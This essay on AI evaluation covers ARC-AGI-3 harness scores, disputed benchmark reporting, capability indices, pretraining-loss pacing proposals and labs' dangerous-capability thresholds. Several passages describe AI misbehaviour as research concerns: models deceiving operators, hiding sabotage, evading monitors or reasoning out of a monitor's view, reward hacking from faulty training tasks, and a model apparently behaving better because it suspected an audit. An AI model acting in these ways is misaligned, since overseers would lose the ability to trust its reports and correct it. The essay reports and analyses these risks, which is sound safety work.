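The adapter let Astra keep what it had worked out on earlier moves, but didn't give it a search engine or a way to run code. In these games, a player may discover a rule on one move and need it fifty moves later. With the standard harness, Astra had to work the rule out again unless it had written it down, which helps explain why the lower-scoring runs cost more. Where both set-ups solved a game at the same reasoning effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

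The bottom rows show an odd result: with the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. The adapter also raised the score with no reasoning effort from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra had no hidden reasoning at that setting, the gain must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation.

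ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The standard harness score compares models that all have the same minimal interface, and the adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its own developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

That is a sensible policy, but the standard score also depends on a harness, which doesn't let the model remember its own recent thoughts as every human player can. The adapter is closer to the human conditions in this respect, but neither harness matches them in others. The models received each picture as an exact grid of symbols, and Astra could keep written notes while the people had no scratch pad.

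### One model from 13% to 95%

OpenAI had found the same problem with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Bigio and Sanders noticed that the official harness of the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had access to its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI changed both settings to match ChatGPT and Codex, and Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled while it used a sixth as many output tokens.

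Other researchers went further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness in which the model writes the rules of each game as a computer program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and plans its moves inside it. These are Sol's results on the same 25 games with the same weights:

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
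|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Saved reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema also benefited from reruns. If Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with more reasoning effort and kept the better score. They used a similar rule to reach 99% with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. That result is the score of a system that used both models, not of either model alone.

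Extra tools don't guarantee a high score. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, to play the games with memory and code execution, and it scored 5.2% on the public set, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The score also depends on the harness's design, which may include its designers' own knowledge of the games. To show this, ARC Prize built a harness that replays recorded human moves and can finish every public game without any intelligence from the model.

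An earlier experiment shows the same risk in a milder form. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

On TR87, the model could read the grid and play well once it had a suitable strategy, so its score of zero in the plain set-up was a poor measure of its ability. The strategy didn't carry over to BP35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that specially engineered harnesses are no use for measuring progress towards AGI. That is a fair judgement on a harness that works for some games and not others, but it is less persuasive for OpenAI's adapter, which changes two general settings and worked on nearly all of the 55 semi-private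 games.

These scores also come from two different sets of games. The paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description. Until ARC Prize explains this discrepancy, comparing Sol's 38.3% on one set with Astra's 99.9% on the other doesn't reliably measure how much the model improved.

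### How the 99.9% travelled

OpenAI's launch page listed 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra used OpenAI's own harness, but the table didn't say that Sol's figure came from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that on the standard harness Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The site admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures.

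The Next Web also argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. This is only partly right, because developers can switch on the same features through OpenAI's programming interface, and ChatGPT and Codex users already get saved reasoning and compaction. For them, the adapter score is probably the better guide.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score around the launch, from 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists to 99.99% on the live page. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal. ARC Prize's table lists an adapter score of 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI states that it reports the best result at any effort, so it may simply have replaced the first score with the second.

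Choosing the best of six settings made little difference with the adapter, because its six scores average 98.3%. It would matter far more with the standard harness, where the best score is 62.7% and the average is 44.7%.

Another correction lowered Astra's rate on OpenAI's hallucination test from 4.2% to 2%, and a later one returned it to 4.2%. Sol's score on a test of hacking skill was corrected from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get a better number. The corrections don't prove that OpenAI did this, and some of them favoured Anthropic's models.

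By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-6.2 reached 100% only with the provider adapter, as Faisal notes, so the choice of harness still matters when someone reports that a model has "solved" the benchmark.

### Recalling facts with and without search

To compare the two grades on a single ability, suppose a tester asks a model 100 short factual questions, once from memory and once with web search. The tester then gives the same questions to a group of adults under both conditions, with the same time limit. The numbers in this example are invented.

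| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from memory | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Model with search | 93 | 3 | 4 |
| Average adult from memory | 20 | 4 | 76 |
| Average adult with search | 88 | 5 | 7 |

The model knows far more than the average adult, but it makes things up much more often. Without search, it would exceed the AGI score's limit of 5% wrong answers. A grader who tested only the finished product, with search, would record 3% wrong and might conclude that the model no longer had this weakness.

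With search, the test instead measures how well the system decides what to look for, judges which pages to trust and notices when a question makes no sense. Hendrycks and colleagues include a question about how Napoleon won his South African campaign, although he never fought one. A search might well return pages about a different war, and the system would still have to reject the question.

The fair comparisons between the model and adults are 50 against 20 from memory and 93 against 88 with search. Comparing the model using search to adults without it, 93 against 20, would credit the model with the search engine's work. Burnell and colleagues' rule about equal tools prevents this mistake.

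The result from memory still helps predict how the product will behave, because a system that is wrongly confident of an answer may not search for it. If it skipped the search on a fifth of the questions, and those questions were no easier or harder than the rest, it would get about nine in 100 wrong instead of three. A company that uses the product offline should expect about 35 wrong answers in 100. Someone who only wants to know how often the product misleads its users needs the result with search, measured with the system deciding for itself when to search.

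### What a score should come with

Both grades are useful if readers know which one they have. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score depends on the exact model version, its settings, its limits on time and computing power, the harness, and the marking method. ARC Prize covers much of this. Its policy is to label the harness, keep web search off, declare any other tools, and publish settings, costs, and replays of the games. These details, together with the human conditions that Burnell and colleagues ask for, make a short record for each of Astra's best runs.

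| | Standard run | Adapter run |
|---|---|---|
| Model and effort | GPT-6 Astra, maximum | GPT-6 Astra, high |
| Kept between moves | Astra's own visible notes | Hidden reasoning and a compacted conversation |
| Search or code tools | None | None |
| Test | 55 semi-private games | 55 semi-private games |
| Cost | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Human conditions | First attempt, no code tools or scratch pad | First attempt, no code tools or scratch pad |
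| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The record should also state how many times the tester ran the model. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so the gap of about a point between Astra's adapter scores at high and maximum effort could be due to chance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 and a set of maze tasks. It averages repeated runs, publishes the individual results and counts how often an agent ran out of time.

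That study also explains the limits of its maze score. A system gets full marks for a maze if it uses no more than 70% of the steps the benchmark allows. The formula looks much like ARC Prize's, but it has no human baseline, so a score of 100% would not show that a system had matched people.

The record should include budgets because spending more can raise a score, although Astra's results show that it doesn't always. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, yet all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that. It would be better for ARC Prize to publish an exception than to have a limit that readers can't rely on.

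Most launch announcements fall well short of this standard. OpenAI lists Humanity's Last Exam only with tools and ScreenSpot-Pro only without them, so readers can't tell how much tools affect performance on either test. Reuel and Hardy found that the technical document for Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Chen also wants companies to explain what changed when they revise a published score, which would have prevented much of the confusion in September.

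### Which grade bears on risk

The deployed system is what can harm a company's users, so their present risk depends on the whole product, including its safeguards. OpenAI's launch page reports an internal test of unsafe behaviour while operating a computer, in which the company ran two models with and without Auto-review, an added safety check on an agent's actions.

| | Unsafe results without Auto-review | Unsafe results with Auto-review |
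|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Sol's rate was about nine times Astra's without the check and less than two and a half times Astra's with it. A regulator who saw only the results without the check would overestimate the danger from Sol as OpenAI normally offers it, but would have a better idea of what might happen if the check failed or someone turned it off.

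Deciding whether to release a model requires a different test, because people will keep building tools for it after release. Sol's weights were the same when it scored 13% and when it scored 95%, so anyone who judged its ability from the official harness would have badly underestimated what other people could get it to do. A low score on a test of a dangerous skill could be falsely reassuring in the same way if the model was tested in a plain set-up.

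Before release, testers should therefore give a model the best harness they can build, remove the safeguards, and allow for better harnesses later. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, since it can't take them back once somebody finds a way to make the model more dangerous. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict access or add new checks, but each change produces a different system to which the old grade may no longer apply.

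## The case that risk rises with overall capability

Even with the best harness, testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and they rarely have time to look for all of those. If risk rises with overall capability, a general measure could partly make up for this. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a model that has moved ahead in mathematics, coding and science has probably also improved at things nobody tested, including harmful ones. A higher overall score would give testers a reason to look for new dangers, although it wouldn't identify them.

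A model that writes faulty code and loses track of a plan after an hour can't carry out a serious cyberattack, whether a criminal is directing it or it has acquired harmful aims of its own. Most of the skills needed for an attack are ordinary. Someone breaking into a power company's network has to read documentation, write programs, notice mistakes and try again, and companies use models for the same tasks. Morris and colleagues describe most dangerous skills as "dual use" for this reason, and call capabilities the prerequisites for AI risks.

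### Risks at each performance level

Their levels paper links kinds of risk to levels of performance:

| Level | Risks most likely to appear |
|---|---|
| Narrow AI, Emerging AGI, Competent AGI | Misuse by people, deliberate or accidental; tasks done wrongly |
| Expert AGI | Job losses and economic disruption, as AI becomes able to replace workers in more industries |
| Exceptional AGI and superintelligence | Extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators to achieve a badly specified goal |

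The last row gives the best reason to look at overall capability. An operator who knows less chemistry than a system can still catch it in a lie by checking its code, its bookkeeping or its explanations. These checks get harder as the system overtakes the operator in more fields, so the danger comes more from a broad advantage than from any single skill.

Not every risk grows with capability. Morris and colleagues expect an Expert AGI to make fewer of the mistakes that cause trouble at lower levels. They also think the speed of progress affects risk. If AI moves up the levels faster than regulators and diplomats can respond, the first country to reach superintelligence might gain a large military advantage. Morris and colleagues base these predictions on reasoning, without data, and want a fuller analysis of the risks at each level.

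### Safe because limited

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives this view some support. In it, the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. The first of the report's eight claims is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). Other claims concern the models' aims and the safeguards around them.

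METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

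If METR is right, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable, even if their aims stay the same. Anthropic's report lists a related limitation, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The margin may already be small for automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, also rated the catastrophic risk from July's models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in this area.

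Covert capability is narrower than overall capability. A model could get better at translating poetry without getting better at hiding sabotage. Covert and overall capability probably rise together in practice, because slipping a harmful change past reviewers takes programming skill, planning and a good idea of what the reviewers will check.

### One index from many benchmarks

Comparing models' overall capability is difficult because they often haven't been tested on the same benchmarks. Developers stop using benchmarks that have become too easy, and the newest ones are too hard to distinguish between older models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by estimating the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as combining nearly 40 benchmarks. The index put GPT-5 at 150.

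Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which belongs to the family of item response theory. It assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores.

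Suppose that *a* is 0.1 for both a school exam and a research exam, and that an older model scored 73% on the school exam and 18% on the research exam. By the formula, the research exam is 25 points harder. The scale has no natural zero, so we can place the older model at 130, which puts the school exam at 120 and the research exam at 145. Model A then takes only the school exam, and Model B only the research exam.

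| | School exam (difficulty 120) | Research exam (difficulty 145) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 18% | 130 |
| Model A | 88% | Not taken; 38% predicted | 140 |
| Model B | Not taken; 92% predicted | 50% | 145 |

Model B ranks higher despite a much lower raw score. If the research exam tested hacking, the predicted 38% would be a warning about an ability that nobody had tested in Model A.

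In this example the comparison depends on one older model. The real index has many such links, and Epoch AI publishes the remaining uncertainty. For example, it scores OpenAI's o3 at about 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. But the formula determines the spacing of the scale, so ten points near the top needn't represent the same improvement as ten points lower down, let alone the same increase in danger.

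### From general scores to hacking scores

There is much less evidence that a general score predicts a dangerous ability than that ordinary benchmarks correlate with one another. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by checking them against known results. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure, such as the first principal component of the model's scores across benchmarks, and used it to predict the specific score.

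Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* summarises work that forecasts scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and on tests of software engineering and AI research. The method predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then uses that rating to predict its hacking score. It therefore treats a rating from everyday conversations as useful information about hacking. However, the summary gives separate forecasts for agents with basic prompts and tools and for agents with carefully optimised ones, so the same rating corresponds to two quite different predicted levels of hacking skill.

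Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) compared the general capability scores of dozens of models with their results on safety benchmarks. More capable models tended to know more about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also tended to do better on many tests that developers presented as evidence of safety, so a company could pass off general progress as safety progress. The models studied predate reasoning models and today's heavy use of reinforcement learning, so the exact correlations are now mainly of historical interest.

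### A limit on pretraining loss

In late 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether a general measure, pretraining loss, could also be used to set the pace of AI development. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If the model gives a probability *p* to the piece of text that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a long text that the model hasn't seen. It leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful actions.

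OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, while acknowledging that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

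Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarises a wide range of abilities, it saturates more slowly than most benchmarks, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. So it might give an early warning of abilities that nobody has tested. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

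OpenAI may reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, so at the newer rate the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. But the test text is a fairly small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

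He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for an early warning, because a developer might know that a new model will be more capable without knowing whether it will be better at proving theorems or at breaking into computers.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises several difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to tests that a regulator could act on, and nobody knows how low they can go. They also leave out progress made after pretraining, which became the main point of Anthropic's reply.

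### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of his company's models on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he wouldn't base a limit on it because he thinks it has three drawbacks for that purpose.

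It doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) give matching figures from his charts. The index is Anthropic's own version of ECI, which the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as combining internal and public benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index |
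|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to provide "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may also be capable.

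It's unclear how much progress would continue under a limit. Vladimir Ivanov studied reasoning models with public weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same loss, the index rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). On that evidence, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to leading closed models, and developers who couldn't improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

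Loss is also easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer can make it look worse with almost no effect on revenue, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining or using a different training objective. Lowering a model's index is harder, because the developer has to make the product worse or lie about it.

Larsen and colleagues note that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose that one token in a thousand in the test text contains a Z and that the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a billion. This adds about 0.021 to the model's average loss, enough to hide nearly a year of OpenAI's progress at the rate before 2026, or about seven weeks at the newer rate. The model would be just as useful for nearly everything else. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be good,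 though they think other ways to slow development would be better.

Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies towards riskier training. They could start from a smaller pretrained model and apply far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of automated tasks for this stage, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want. 机器之心 reports that the company has linked some recent incidents to such faulty tasks.

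Anthropic offers evidence that stronger pretraining may be safer. It compared four models that went through the same later training, using an automated audit that scored each for misaligned behaviour (lower is better). The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

The most capable model behaved best in the audit, which complicates the claim that risk rises with capability. But the audit measured how the models behaved, not how much damage one bad action could do, and that damage probably grows with capability. The audit also covered only four models, and Kaplan admits that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it suspected an audit. Stronger pretraining could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out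 their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will also improve.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: an index like ECI for the finished model, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the results. Only the index measures general capability, so his proposal relies less on general capability than a single limit would. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance.

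The two chief scientists agree on more than their exchange suggests. Pachocki's limits would also use other measurements, and Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than training compute. Laws in California and New York define frontier models partly by whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Faisal, most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, were trained with fewer. Both men work for companies that any limit would constrain, and Anthropic's argument relies partly on its own index and audit.

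### When developers target an ability

机器之心 gives both loss and index for ten Claude models, from 3.5 Sonnet to an unreleased model from November. The correlation between the two is −0.98, negative because a lower loss is better. For the four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, the correlation is only 0.08. Anthropic improved its pretraining and its reinforcement learning together over the longer period, so nearly any measure of progress would have followed the same trend. OpenAI improved one kind of training much more than the other across its four models, which is why the correlation there is so weak.

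The correlation between general capability and hacking skill could break down in the same way. It exists because developers have trained most models on broad collections of text and code, so hacking skill has improved along with everything else. Suppose Model A's developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on the hacking exam falls from the predicted 38% to 5%. If the index combines forty tests of similar difficulty, it falls by less than half a point. Anyone who used the index to predict the model's hacking skill would greatly overestimate it.

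The opposite mistake, assuming a model is harmless because its index is low, is more dangerous. A criminal group could take a mediocre model with public weights and train it intensively on hacking. Its index would barely move, and past correlations would suggest it was harmless, although few of the models behind those correlations had similar training. Even a very strong correlation can't show how a model will perform after a kind of training that earlier models never had.

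General measures are still useful for models that developers train in the usual broad way. If a new model scores well above all earlier ones, its developer should expect its harmful abilities to have grown too, and should test for them before release. A false alarm would only mean some unnecessary testing. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, and a regulator shouldn't use it to excuse a model from testing without knowing what the developer, or anyone else with access to the model's weights, has trained it to do.

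## The case that risk depends on particular dangerous abilities

A regulator can start from a particular harm, rather than a model's overall capability, and ask what abilities a model would need to cause it. Designing a dangerous virus takes specialist biology, while shutting down a power grid takes skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A model may have one of these skills without the other, so it could become able to cause one of these harms while its total score stays low.

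Although Hendrycks and colleagues devised the AGI score, they treat the main dangers separately from it. They define several "strategically relevant" types of AI and note that some of them "can arrive before or after AGI". Four describe specific hazards:

- Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new, infectious pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks, in several stages, on critical infrastructure such as energy grids and financial systems.
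- Self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- Recursive AI can do all the work of AI research and development without people, and so create markedly more advanced systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues also define superintelligence and "replacement AI", which does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Superintelligence could hardly come before AGI, because it greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. The definitions of the four specific hazards don't require them to come before or after AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't link any of them to an AGI score.

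### Ten abilities and four hazards

The table rates the ten abilities in the AGI score against these four hazards. The ratings are rough judgements based on the definitions, and specialists might change several of them. The last column lists the parts of each ability that have little bearing on any of the hazards, with their points in the score.

| Ability | Pandemic | Cyberwarfare | Self-sustaining | Recursive | Parts with little bearing |
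|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | High | Some | Some | Some | History (2) |
| Reading and writing | High | High | High | High | – |
| Mathematics | Some | Some | Little | High | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | High | High | High | High | – |
| Working memory | Some | High | High | High | Memory for sounds (2) |
| Long-term memory storage | Some | Some | High | High | – |
| Long-term memory retrieval | High | Some | Some | Some | – |
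| Visual processing | Some | Little | Some | Some | Making images and video (3) |
| Auditory processing | Little | Some | Little | Little | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgment (1 each) |
| Speed | Little | Some | Little | Little | Simple reaction time (1) |

Hearing gets "some" for cyberwarfare only because a convincing voice could help an attacker trick an employee over the phone. Keeping a beat wouldn't help with that or with anything else on the list.

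The parts in the last column are worth 11 points, and GPT-5 missed seven of those points. A later model that gained only those seven would score 64% instead of 57% without coming noticeably closer to posing any of the four hazards.

A model can also become more dangerous without its score rising. GPT-5 already had full marks for science, which require only the knowledge of a very good high school student. If a developer trained it until it knew as much as a leading virologist, its science score would stay the same. Most well-educated adults couldn't build a pathogen or disable a power grid, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a system could do either.

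### One missing step

A small improvement can matter a lot because a harmful project usually needs several steps to succeed. Suppose a cyberattack has four steps, and a model succeeds at three of them 90% of the time but at the fourth only 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the attack works about 7% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Raising the fourth step's success rate to 90% makes the attack work about 66% of the time, nine times as often. If these were four of 100 equally weighted tasks on a general test, the model's average would rise by only 0.8 points.

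A person can sometimes supply a step that a model cannot perform. A criminal already skilled at that step could have used the earlier model, so a model that can perform it would matter most to people without the skill. The danger therefore depends partly on who is using the model, and no test of the model alone can show that.

### Thresholds for separate hazards

AI companies' safety frameworks use dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific ability at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four such thresholds. Anthropic still listed the July version as current in December.

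| Threshold | What would cross it |
|---|---|
| Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and to use them |
| New chemical or biological weapons | AI that can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
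| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge |
| Automated research | AI that fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself |

The first two thresholds differ in both the user and the weapon. A model that explains textbook methods clearly might greatly help a novice but not a team that already includes specialists. The threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use the system, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

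Separate thresholds are useful mainly because the hazards require different safeguards. Anthropic filters requests that might help with weapons, and it monitors its own models' work inside the company for signs of sabotage. A rating of "Expert AGI" would not show which safeguard a model needed.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have taken the same approach. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set separate levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Neither version used an AGI level or score as a trigger, although DeepMind researchers had published the Levels of AGI two years earlier.

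Anthropic's policy doesn't use one either, but its threshold for AI research does depend on a general measure. Models can cross it by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. This second test depends on the rate of progress, whatever level capabilities have reached. Measuring overall progress makes sense for AI research, because that research produces better models, but it would make much less sense for biological weapons.

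These thresholds are not entirely firm. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of the policy to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take on its own from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It also says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The choice of hazards still matters outside the company because such frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI notes.

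### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR, an outside group, soon tested the threshold for AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's own capability index.

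| Basis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

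Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

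Cotra also explains why doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output. In an example from Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27 times, which would normally take three years. Algorithmic progress must then be three times as fast, though Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

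Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

rate of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same compute for experiments, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the required labour keeps growing. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

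Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The formula is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If the true acceleration were 1.4 times, the same example would require algorithmic progress at 1.8 times its old rate and a little over three times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

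Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later the company agreed in a stock market filing, but based its decision on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called the judgment uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the company's general direction.

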